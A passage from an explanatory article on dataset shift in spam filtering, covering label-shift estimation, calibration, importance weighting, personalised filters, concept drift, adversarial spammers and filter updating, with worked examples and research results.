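over possible target priors, where the outer sum covers the target examples. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave. It therefore has no false peaks where the procedure could get stuck. The procedure also never needs a model of p(x|y), which would be hard to build for whole messages.

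The 39.2% from the first round is the average of the uncorrected posteriors. Tasche explains that this average estimates the share of spam under covariate shift, when p(y|x) stays fixed. So the same 1,000 unlabelled messages give an estimate of 39.2% spam under covariate shift, but 20% when only the class proportions change.

### Why calibration decides which estimator wins

EM uses the classifier's probabilities without correcting them, so they must be calibrated: among source messages that the classifier scores at 80%, 80% should be spam. Suppose the "click" classifier were overconfident and gave scores of 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%. EM would then estimate a spam share of 30%, because 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5% is also 32%. Black-box shift estimation would still give 20%, since it uses the measured rates at which "click" occurs in spam and legitimate mail.

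Alexandari and colleagues tested how much this matters on image data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They created prior shift by resampling test images to match new class proportions, most of which they drew at random, and measured the squared error in the estimated importance weights. The table gives the median error on CIFAR-10 for the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing. Regularised estimation is a variant of the black-box method that pulls the weights toward 1 to reduce noise.

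| Calibration | EM | Black-box estimation | Regularised estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

Without calibration, EM had almost nine times the error of the black-box method. With the best calibration shown here, it had about a fifth.

Temperature scaling, the most popular calibration method for neural networks, divides all of a network's raw class scores by one number fitted on held-out source data. This makes the network more or less confident overall, but it leaves errors in the average probability given to each class, which can show up in EM's estimates as a false change in the class proportions. Adding a fitted constant to each class's score removes most of these errors.

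EM did not always perform best. When the shift was mild, the calibrated methods were almost equal on CIFAR-10, and regularised estimation beat EM on CIFAR-100 with the largest samples. But on the retinal photographs, where the healthy share fell from 73% to 50%, EM had the lowest error even without calibration.

Better estimates of the prior also improved the classifications. In the same retinal test, correcting the posteriors raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 points with temperature scaling and class constants, using 1,500 photographs for calibration. On CIFAR-100, the gain with that calibration was about 24 points for extreme shifts and 21 points for mild ones, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the change in proportions.

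*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explained why EM does so well once the probabilities are calibrated. EM and the black-box method both work by finding weights that make the classifier's outputs on reweighted source data match its outputs on the target. EM compares the full probabilities, whereas the black-box method compares outputs only through a confusion matrix. When the matrix counts only the predicted classes, a message scored at 51% and one scored at 99% both count as "spam". To check that this loss of information was responsible, Garg and colleagues calibrated EM using only the confusion matrix, and it then performed similarly to the black-box method. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

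They also proved that EM converges to the true prior if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. With several classes, calibration here means that the whole list of probabilities must be right, not just each class's probability on its own. In a two-class example, they showed that the error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Poor calibration can therefore go unnoticed on source data and cause errors only once the class proportions change.

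### Newer estimators

Recent papers still build on these two approaches. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) summarises both and also attributes the difference between them to the calibration information that a confusion matrix loses.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds a prior belief about the class proportions to EM. In its simplest form, this acts like adding imaginary examples of each class to the totals before calculating the shares, so that the estimate for a rare class does not depend entirely on a few real ones. The method adjusts the number of imaginary examples as it runs. Hu and Barria tested it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using classifiers trained on data in which some classes were far more common than others. For the target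 data, they either shuffled which classes were common and which were rare or drew the proportions at random. They report that Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between estimated and true proportions, was up to 40% lower than with the best earlier methods.

A second version updates the estimate after each new example, and they report that this gives an improvement of up to 12%. This version would suit a mailbox like Graham's, where the share of spam varied by the hour. It has to trade speed against precision, as does estimating from a recent batch of mail. Lipton and colleagues noted that a longer batch reduces sampling error but gives a less current estimate.

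Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, estimate class proportions by counting predicted classes rather than averaging probabilities. Their method, LEIP, first counts the predicted classes among the examples the classifier is most confident about and uses the result as a provisional prior. It then works through the remaining examples from most to least confident, correcting each posterior with the current prior and adding the most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects every example again using the completed count, and its estimate is the share of these new predictions in each class.

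They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using 50 random sets of class proportions for each severity of shift. For extreme shifts on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 calibration images and temperature scaling with class constants, the mean squared error was 0.0021 for LEIP, 0.0032 for EM, 0.0047 for regularised estimation and 0.0501 for counting predictions. Without calibration, a version of regularised estimation that uses only the predicted classes had the lowest error, 0.0039. LEIP's error was 0.0126 and EM's was 0.0141, so the newer method still needs calibration.

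LEIP also needs classes that are easy to tell apart, because it estimates proportions by counting the classifier's best guesses. In the "click" mailbox, it would label all 320 messages containing the word as spam and estimate that 32% of the mailbox is spam, although only half of those messages are. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume an accurate classifier. That assumption is reasonable for their tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but it might not hold for ambiguous emails.

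The researchers also disagree about how to measure the source prior in EM. Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging the classifier's probabilities on held-out source data. If its average probability for spam is 55% when the true share is 50%, using 55% as the source prior prevents EM from estimating a shift where there is none. Zhang and colleagues got better results by counting the actual labels when they converted their estimates into weights.

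Zhang and colleagues found that a more accurate prior did not always improve macro-averaged recall, their preferred measure. This is the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged over classes with equal weight. Under extreme shifts, correcting the posteriors slightly raised accuracy but substantially lowered macro-averaged recall. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

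This result may reflect the choice of measure more than the correction. Macro-averaged recall gives a class with ten examples the same importance as one with a thousand, so each mistake on the rare class lowers the score a hundred times as much. The best strategy for that measure is to choose the class with the highest p(x|y), whatever the target prior. A calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of each class, as in CIFAR-10, already does this, so we should expect any correction that changes its decisions to lower the score. An engineer who cares equally about every class should weight the errors to reflect that.

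### When the correction fails

In all of these image experiments, the researchers produced the shift by resampling, which keeps p(x|y) fixed by design. The results show how well the estimators work when p(x|y) stays fixed, but not how often that happens in real mail.

Suppose spammers rewrite their messages, and a filter that used to catch 95% of spam now catches 60%, while still flagging 2% of legitimate mail. If 20% of mail is still spam, the filter flags 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6% of messages. Black-box estimation, which assumes the old 95% catch rate, estimates the spam share as (0.136 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 12.5%. An engineer who trusted this estimate would lower every message's spam score, and the filter would miss even more of the new spam.

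A medical test's error rates can change with how common the disease is. The study by Murad and colleagues implied that a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where a disease is rare might have 85% and 81% where it is common. If 40% of people in the second place have the disease, 45.4% will test positive. Using the error rates from the first place, the estimated prevalence would be (0.454 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 51% instead of 40%.

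Some changes within a class can still be corrected. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses and assuming that only the subclasses' proportions change. This would suit the office worker whose email provider deletes 95% of the spam containing "prescription" and half of the other spam. The deletions change the overall mix of spam but not the spam within each of these two groups. The method estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data, so it works only if the distribution of features within each subclass it finds stays the same.

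A new class is a harder problem because no adjustment to the existing probabilities can account for it. A company might train a program to sort its mail into invoices, orders and complaints, and then start to receive job applications. The source prior for applications is zero, so calculating their importance weight would require division by zero. If the company leaves the class out, the program will assign every application to one of the three old classes, and the estimated proportions of those classes will be wrong too. Someone has to label examples of the new class.

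Poor calibration can make the corrected probabilities wrong even when the target prior is known exactly. For the two words in the first section that always occur together, Graham's formula gives odds of 9,801 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. If 1% of the mail is spam, the correction divides the odds by 99, so the corrected probability of spam is 99% when it should be 50%. The remedy is to calibrate the filter's scores on held-back labelled source mail before applying the correction. Alexandari and colleagues note that with only two classes, their version of temperature scaling reduces to an older method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers.

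## What if only the mix of inputs changes?

Under covariate shift, the right answer for any particular message stays the same. A classifier that gave the correct probability for every possible input would need no correction. Real classifiers are less accurate, and errors that hardly mattered with the old mix of inputs can become important with the new one.

One source of error is a model too simple to fit the whole range of inputs, because training makes it most accurate where examples are most common. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which a straight line is fitted to y = x³ − x plus some noise. In the source, x is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. In the target, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The curve is the same in both, but the best line has a slope of +0.5 for the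 source and −0.73 for the target. Leaving out the noise, the source line has a mean squared error of about 0.20 on the target, against 0.004 for the target's own best line. A word's weight in a spam filter can have the wrong sign for the same reason.

The other source of error is missing data. If a filter's training mail contained nothing in German, its scores for German messages are guesses, which depend on the form of the model and on any names or numbers the messages share with the training mail. The guesses may be good, but a test on source mail would not show whether they are.

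### Weighting the training examples

Training looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss, where the loss L is a number for how bad a prediction is. The engineer wants a low average on the target, but has labels only for the source. Importance weighting gets from one to the other by multiplying and dividing by pₛ(x):

target loss = Σ pₜ(x) p(y|x) L(f(x), y)

= Σ pₛ(x) p(y|x) × [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] × L(f(x), y)

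The sums cover all inputs and labels. The second line is an average over the source in which each example is weighted by pₜ(x) / pₛ(x). This ratio, the importance weight, depends on the input here, whereas under prior shift it depended on the label. The step is valid only if p(y|x) is the same in both populations and every input that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

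Suppose the company with published (type A) and private (type B) email accounts has 1,000 labelled messages, 900 received by type A accounts and 100 by type B. It wants a filter for a mail server where only 20% of messages go to type A. The weights are 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for type A messages and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for type B.

Suppose also that the filter can use only the impersonal greeting. In the training mail, 87% of messages with the greeting and 68% of those without it are spam, so an unweighted filter marks everything as spam. Only 26% of the server's mail is spam, so the filter is right 26% of the time. With the weights, the two spam rates fall to 48% and 16%, so the filter marks nothing as spam and is right 74% of the time. A filter that marks nothing is useless, but 74% is the best accuracy the greeting alone allows.

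### When weighting is unnecessary

A filter that could also use the account type would be right 90% of the time on either mix, and it would learn the same rule with or without weights.

This holds more generally for a correctly specified model, meaning one that can represent the true p(y|x). Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, the true p(y|x) has the lowest expected loss for each input x, and so the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs. With enough data, weighted and unweighted training both lead to the true p(y|x), and the weights only add noise.

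Few engineers can be sure that their model is correctly specified, and the argument largely leaves out small samples and inputs the source never contained. But it is still a guide to where weighting should help most. In *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) reported that their correction helped most, and most consistently, when the learned model was simpler than the data might suggest.

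### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows pₛ(x) or pₜ(x) for whole messages. An engineer could estimate both and divide pₜ(x) by pₛ(x), but Huang and colleagues pointed out that a small error in a small pₛ(x) can produce a huge weight. Estimating both is also unnecessary because training needs only the ratio.

A common shortcut for estimating importance weights is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no spam labels. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that an input came from the target estimate that input's importance weight. In the company's case, 100 of 1,000 source messages and 800 of 1,000 target messages go to type B accounts. The probability that a type B message came from the target is therefore 800 / 900, or 89%, which gives odds of 8 to 1. If the numbers of source and target inputs differ, the engineer multiplies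 the odds by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

Huang and colleagues' own method, kernel mean matching, chooses the weights so that the averages of many features in the weighted source match their averages in the target. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and it lets the method compare a very large set of features without listing them. With a rich enough kernel, two distributions have the same averages only if they are identical. For m source examples, the method finds the list of weights β that minimises

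½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ

with each weight between 0 and a limit B, and an average weight close to 1. K contains the similarity of every pair of source examples, and κ contains m times each source example's average similarity to the target examples. The second term favors source examples that resemble the target, and the first discourages piling weight onto many near-copies of one another.

The researchers tested this in 23 experiments on standard data sets, deliberately biasing the selection of training examples. Weighting lowered the average error in all 23, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. On one set of breast cancer data, the error fell from 5.0% to 3.3%. Weights calculated from the true selection probabilities gave 3.6%, so estimated weights can do at least as well as exact ones. The method helped even in the experiments that selected examples by label, which breaks the covariate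 shift assumption.

### What weighting costs

The company's 100 type B messages carry 80% of the total weight, so the filter depends mostly on a tenth of its training data. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155

An average over the 1,000 weighted messages is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 155. If only ten of the 1,000 had gone to type B accounts, their weight would be 80 and the effective sample size would be about 16. Huang and colleagues saw no improvement on smaller data sets, and thought that weighting left too few effective examples to learn from. They also proved that, even with perfect weights, the bound on the mismatch between the weighted source averages and the target averages is proportional to

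√(B² / m + 1 / m′)

where B is the largest possible weight and m′ is the number of target examples. By this bound, doubling the largest weight requires four times as many source examples for the same precision.

One remedy is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls the weights toward 1. With λ = 0.5, the company's weights become 0.47 and 2.8, and the effective sample size rises to 500. But type B messages then have only 40% of the total weight, although they make up 80% of the target. The best λ depends on things the engineer doesn't know, including how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang therefore fit a model for each of several values of λ and average their predictions. They proved that, with enough data, the average does as well as the best combination if the model is misspecified and stays close to the unweighted fit if the model is correct. Their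 proofs are for linear regression, so they don't directly cover a spam filter.

Another approach limits the extreme ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) first estimates a relative ratio, which stays bounded because it compares the target with a blend of source and target. It then truncates this estimate and converts it back to an ordinary ratio. The paper's guarantees require far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones, which is realistic for email.

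Weights can also waste data by correcting for changes that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose 10% of the company's training messages and 90% of the target messages have a legal notice at the bottom, and the notice is unrelated to spam or account type. Weights that also correct for the notice would reduce the effective sample size from 155 to 19 with no benefit.

To avoid this, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first use the labelled source data to learn a short summary of each input that keeps what predicts the label. They then estimate the weights from these summaries, with a classifier that separates source from target, and train the final classifier on the weighted summaries. If the summary has d numbers and the original input has p, their bound on the extra target loss shrinks roughly as

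n^(−β / (2β + d)) instead of n^(−β / (2β + p))

where n is the sample size and β now measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data when d is 5, and 2⁵² times as much when p is 100. These are upper bounds, so weighting the full inputs need not be as hopeless as the second figure suggests, and they assume that the summary loses nothing relevant to the label. In tests on six data sets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that differed in whether they used summaries and weights.

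### A filter for each inbox

Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own labelled mail. Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, looked for a way to personalise filters without asking users to label mail. An email provider would train the filters on public collections of spam and legitimate mail, and calculate the weights from each user's unlabelled inbox. This method requires all users to agree about what spam is, which Graham did not assume.

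They built nine test accounts. Seven each used the legitimate mail of a different employee of Enron, an energy company whose email became public during legal proceedings. The other two used postings to German newsgroups on travel and architecture. Each account also received between 2,551 and 6,530 spam messages from a separate source. The training data consisted of 5,000 spam messages sent through blacklisted servers and 5,500 legitimate messages, 500 of them from an eighth Enron employee.

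Bickel and Scheffer compared four filters. The baseline used no weights. A "one size fits all" filter calculated one set of weights from everyone's inboxes combined, and an individual filter calculated weights from the user's inbox alone. The Dirichlet filter combined the user's own weighting model with those of the other users, giving more influence to the models that best fit the user's inbox.

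The researchers measured each filter's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The baseline's AUC was already above 0.99, so they reported how much each filter reduced the remaining gap to 1. Individual weights reduced it by 35–40% when the inbox held many messages, but did worse than the combined weights when it held very few. The Dirichlet filter reduced the gap by about 35% for a brand-new account and by almost 40% once plenty of mail had arrived. A 40% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.990 to 0.994, which could help a provider handling millions of messages a day lose fewer legitimate ones.

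The researchers also varied how much the training data differed from the test data. They tested only on the Enron accounts and replaced some or all of the Enron mail in the training data with other mail. Weighting helped most at intermediate levels of mismatch. It helped less when the mismatch was extreme, because the inboxes then contained kinds of messages that the training data lacked, and weighting can only adjust the influence of examples already in the training data.

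This is good evidence that unlabelled mail can improve a filter, but the inboxes were artificial. Each combined legitimate mail from one source with spam from another, so the differences between them may have been larger or easier to detect than those between real users' inboxes.

### Large neural networks

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it has no training errors to trade off between common and rare inputs. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in that case. They weighted examples by class rather than by input, but the question is the same. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs.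 After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number.

An example's margin, z, measures how far it is on the correct side of the boundary, and for large margins the usual loss is close to e^(−z). Giving the example a weight of 8 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.1 from its margin, because 8e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.1)). Once every example is on the correct side, training keeps increasing the margins, so a fixed subtraction eventually makes no difference. For data that a straight boundary can separate, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops this theory for deep networks.

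Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the loss was at fault rather than the size of the network. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly as the margin z grows, such as 1/z. A weight of 8 is then equivalent to dividing the margin by 8, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. They tested it on cat and dog photographs with ten times as many cats in training, and on photographs of faces in which hair color was correlated with gender. With weights, training with the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than training with the usual one. Raising the weights to a power greater than 1 improved accuracy further, whereas in simple models a power below 1 reduces noise.

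After extensive tuning, a competing method was about 2 points more accurate than the new loss on the cat and dog images, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

The fading effect may also matter less in practice than the experiments suggest. Byrd and Lipton's results for BERT took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, whereas engineers typically fine-tune this language model for three or four. Stopping training early and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, both preserve some of the weights' influence. The 2024 paper *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* still describes the problem in these terms. The 2026 analysis by Jiao and colleagues uses neural networks with a logistic loss, but it caps their scores, so the margins cannot grow without limit.

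### When the classifier sees only some of the features

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on which features the classifier has, as with the pharmacist's mail. For the company's two types of account, p(y|x) is fixed if x includes both the account type and the greeting. If x includes only the greeting, p(y|x) differs between the two types. A message with the impersonal greeting has an 89% probability of being spam if it went to a type A account (720 of 810) and a 5% probability if it went to type B (10 of 190). Moving this greeting-only filter from type A accounts to type B therefore exposes it to concept shift.

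Tasche proved that dropping features preserves covariate shift for every possible target only if the remaining features contain all the information about the label that the full set did. Few short lists of words would meet that condition. Jiao and colleagues' summaries can also fail to meet it, and their general error bound includes a term for the resulting difference in p(y|x) between source and target.

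Weights can still correct the filter if they use the missing feature. Tasche's formula for the new probability is a weighted average over the source messages that look the same to the filter:

pₜ(spam | greeting) = total weight of spam with the greeting / total weight of all messages with the greeting

In the company's 1,000 training messages, 729 type A messages and 19 type B messages contain the greeting. Of these, 648 type A messages and one type B message are spam. With weights of 0.22 for type A and 8 for type B, the formula gives 152 / 314, or 48%, which is correct for the new server. The engineer needs to know the account types only while training the filter.

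If nobody recorded them, the engineer would have to calculate the weights from the greeting alone. Every message with the greeting would then get the same weight (0.42), which cancels out of the formula. The filter would still estimate the probability of spam as 87%.

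## How has the evidence for spam changed over time?

Even a filter used on only one mailbox encounters new populations of mail, because next year's mail will differ from last year's. Spam researchers call this concept drift, using the term loosely for any change over time, including changes in the share of spam and in its topics.

### The share of spam

Early research mostly treated spam filtering as sorting a fixed collection of messages. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that filtering a live account was a different problem, partly because the prior probability of spam keeps changing. For example, he cited Kristian Eide, who counted his spam and legitimate mail for a month while comparing filters. The daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%, so the prior odds varied by a factor of 19.

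To study a longer period, Fawcett needed dated spam and dated legitimate mail from the same person, but he knew of no public collection that had both. He combined another man's 2002 spam archive (about 146 messages a week) with legitimate mail he had saved himself (about 12 a week). The weekly share of spam in this composite mailbox ranged from 67% to 99%. These percentages are probably too high, since he counted only the legitimate messages he chose to keep, but their variation is still informative.

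Some changes in spam volume had nothing to do with any particular user. In 2002, many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, and spam surged around the world. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) studied a mailbox in which spam dropped abruptly in November 2008, when McColo, a hosting company, was shut down ("ham" is legitimate mail).

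To see how much a moving prior matters, Fawcett calculated how much of the total possible cost of mistakes comes from missed spam:

p(spam) × cost of a miss / [p(spam) × cost of a miss + p(legitimate) × cost of a false positive]

If losing a real message is ten times as bad as reading a spam, this fraction was 4% on the day with the least spam in Eide's data and 47% on the day with the most. The better filter at 4% might not be the better one at 47%. An engineer can correct a filter's probabilities for a new prior, but only with a current estimate of that prior. Fawcett suggested an average that gives older days less weight, but left open how best to track the prior.

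### Words that gain and lose value

The content of spam changes too. According to Fawcett, "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong predictors of spam until scams asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank became popular. This spam declined quickly after the police arrested those responsible, though variants continued. In April 2003, sellers used spam to advertise playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign ended quickly, and few of its distinctive words remained useful to a filter.

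Fawcett looked for such episodes in the 2002 spam archive with a chi-squared test, which compares a word's count in one week with its weekly average. In its simplest form, the test calculates

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

and a result above 6.63 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A word that averages three appearances a week would pass with eight. Fawcett called it a burst if a word passed at this level and appeared more than four times that week.

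Some words, including "click" and "free", came and went throughout the year. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" had bursts in week 18, and "christmas" had one late in the year. Fawcett concluded that spam is a mixture of constant, periodic and episodic topics, so one vocabulary does not simply replace another.

The 1% figure is optimistic because the test treats each appearance of a word as independent, even though a message can repeat a word and the same mailing can arrive several times. But it is hard to attribute four related words in the same week to chance. A bigger limitation is that the archive contained only spam, so it shows changes in p(w|spam) but not in p(w|non-spam), the other half of the likelihood ratio.

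As a hypothetical example, suppose "nigeria" normally occurs in 0.1% of both spam and legitimate mail, but in 5% of spam during a month-long campaign. Its likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 50 during the campaign, then returns to 1. A filter trained on the whole year would use a ratio of about 5, which is ten times too low during the campaign and five times too high in the other eleven months.

Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the features, as it did with the company's greeting-only filter. A letter about a Nigerian bank account was spam both before and during the campaign, but the probability of spam given only the word "nigeria" changed.

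### Senders who react to the filter

Fads and arrests would change spam even if nobody filtered it. Fawcett described a separate cause of drift, an arms race between filters and spammers. Spammers want their messages to be indistinguishable from legitimate mail, so once filters rely on a feature, spammers have a reason to change it, and it can lose its value as evidence. The causal argument for prior shift fails in this case because how senders write for a given purpose depends on the classifier.

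Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In general terms, the sender gains something from each spam that gets through, and altering a message costs something. An alteration is worthwhile if

value of a delivered spam × increase in the chance of delivery > cost of the alteration

The filter's designer can work out the sender's best choice in advance. Let A(x) be the version of message x that is most profitable to send. The designer then replaces the old distribution of spam with the one that would result from the alterations:

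p′(z|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = z

The rest of Bayes' rule stays the same if legitimate senders don't react to the filter. A message becomes more suspicious if it is what a spammer would produce by altering a typical spam. Dalvi and colleagues reported that, in spam experiments, a classifier built this way could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

Their solution covers one round of the game, in which the sender responds to an ordinary naive Bayes filter. If the sender learns about the new filter, the most profitable alteration may change, and the calculation has to be redone. The solution also needs figures for the sender's costs and gains, which the designer can usually only guess. Even without exact figures, the inequality is useful because it implies that evidence should last longer when it is expensive for the sender to change. *Adversarial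 classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, still calls the 2004 work pioneering.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested a spam filter on whole messages, on headers alone and on bodies alone. It did best on whole messages, almost as well on headers, and much worse on bodies. They inferred that bodies change faster than headers, and suggested that spammers often rewrite their text but keep distributing it in much the same way. They did not test this explanation.

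### Why the order of the test matters

Researchers often evaluate a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle the labelled examples, divide them into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This overstates a filter's accuracy when mail changes over time. If the playing-card campaign sent a user 100 messages, about 90 would be in the training data each time, so the filter would already have been trained on the vocabulary of the ten it was tested on. In real use, the filter has to classify the first of those messages before it has been trained on any of them.

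The alternative is to present messages in the order they arrived and let the filter learn only from earlier ones. Martins da Cruz and Cormack cite earlier work showing that this evaluates spam filters more accurately.

Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006), in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, tested their main filter both by cross-validation and on mail in date order. Its error rate was 4.4% under cross-validation. In date order, the rate averaged 5.6% on one data set and 6.1% on another, even though the filter was updated daily. The two tests used different mail, so the difference is only suggestive.

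### Ways of updating a filter

The simplest response to drift is to retrain the filter regularly on a sliding window of recent mail and discard the rest. The window's length is hard to choose because a long window contains obsolete campaigns and a short one contains too few examples. A word that occurs in 0.2% of legitimate mail has about a 37% chance of being absent from a window with 500 legitimate messages, and a filter can't estimate a likelihood ratio from a count of zero.

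Another option is to keep the old mail and add only the messages the filter got wrong. This takes little storage and focuses on what is new, but someone has to find the mistakes. It also leaves the list of features unchanged, so a new campaign's words may still have no weight. Reselecting the features periodically fixes this, but the engineer has to store old messages so the program can count the new words in them.

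An ensemble is a group of classifiers that vote. Each member can learn from a different period, and the engineer drops old or inaccurate members as new ones are added. But each member is trained on only part of the data, so it may be less accurate than a classifier trained on all of it.

Delany and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of 10,000 emails, each covering about a year. The filters learned from the first 1,000 messages and classified the rest in date order. The main filter classified each message using the three most similar messages it had stored. Every day it stored the messages it had misclassified, and every month it reselected its features, a combination the researchers had already found effective in *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (2005). The best ensemble had up to ten members of the same type and dropped those with above-average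 error on the most recent block of mail. The sliding window held 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages and moved once a month.

The table gives the results for the first and second collections. Average error is the mean of the other two columns.

| Method | Average error | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mistakes and new features | 5.6%, 6.1% | 8.0%, 7.2% | 3.3%, 5.0% |
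| Best ensemble | 7.0%, 7.5% | 12.7%, 6.7% | 1.2%, 8.2% |
| Monthly sliding window | 13.4%, 13.9% | 24.7%, 18.5% | 2.2%, 9.2% |

The window did badly, but the test put it at a disadvantage. It held only 1,000 messages and was up to a month out of date, while the main filter kept its old examples and learned every day. A larger window that moved more often might have done better.

The difference between the main filter and the ensemble was not statistically significant, and it may have little to do with drift. The ensembles also did worse under cross-validation, which ignored the order of the mail, with error rates of 6.2% to 6.7% compared with 4.4% for the main filter.

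These false-positive rates are too high for a filter that deletes mail, so the researchers also ran versions that needed stronger evidence before marking a message as spam. The main filter then marked 2.2% and 2.3% of legitimate mail as spam in the two collections, and the ensemble marked 1.2% and 0.6%. But the ensemble missed about 19% and 38% of spam, while the main filter missed 7% and 12%.

Whether the ensemble or the main filter is better depends on the share of mail that is spam, as Fawcett had warned. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed spam, then at the error rates from the second collection, the ensemble is better when less than about 40% of mail is spam, and the main filter is better above that. Within a month, the share of spam in Eide's mail was at times below that level and at times above it.

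It is also uncertain how quickly a filter's performance declines as its training mail gets older. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained filters on progressively older months of mail and tested them all on the same recent month. They measured the gap between AUC and 1, as Bickel and Scheffer did for their personalised filters. In one mailbox, the gap was 0.02% with training mail from the month before the test, and 0.1% to 0.2% with mail from about six or seven months before. In another, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that performance may not have declined.

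Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that old mail can sometimes still train an acceptable filter, contrary to the common belief that only recent mail will do. The two papers are hard to compare directly because Martins da Cruz and Cormack used far more training mail and a different kind of classifier. AUC also measures only how well a filter ranks messages, so it would not show that a threshold had become wrong. Their tests lasted less than a year and covered two people's mail.

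### Late and missing labels

Adding each day's mistakes works as described only if the user reports them all promptly. People notice spam in their inbox, but a legitimate message in the spam folder may stay there unread. Suppose that in a month a filter misses 40 spams and wrongly blocks ten legitimate messages, and the user reports all the missed spams but only one of the blocked messages. If a word occurs in four of the missed spams and five of the blocked messages, the filter will receive four new spam examples containing the word and at most one legitimate example. After the update, the filter will treat the word as stronger evidence of spam than it is. It may then block more legitimate messages containing the word, and the user won't report most of those either.

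Sometimes new labels are available for only one class. For example, a company can collect new spam at addresses that nobody uses for real mail, but it may have no right to read its users' legitimate messages. Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested filters trained on spam and legitimate mail of different ages. In their first mailbox, training on new spam and old legitimate mail gave worse results than training on old mail for both. The filter missed almost no spam, but it marked a rapidly increasing share of legitimate mail as spam, even when the legitimate examples were only a month or two older. With new legitimate mail and old spam, the filter made the opposite error, letting spam through.

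The filter had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. In its training data, any sign of a recent date perfectly predicted spam, and every message in the test was recent. Removing the headers eliminated the problem but increased the overall error about tenfold. Removing only the explicit dates in the headers did not measurably help.

To find the remaining clues, the researchers trained the same filter to tell old messages from new ones and looked at the features it used. These included the names and software versions of mail servers, time-based identification codes, and the dates that email programs insert above a quoted reply. After they removed these clues, old spam combined with new legitimate mail worked nearly as well as new mail of both kinds.

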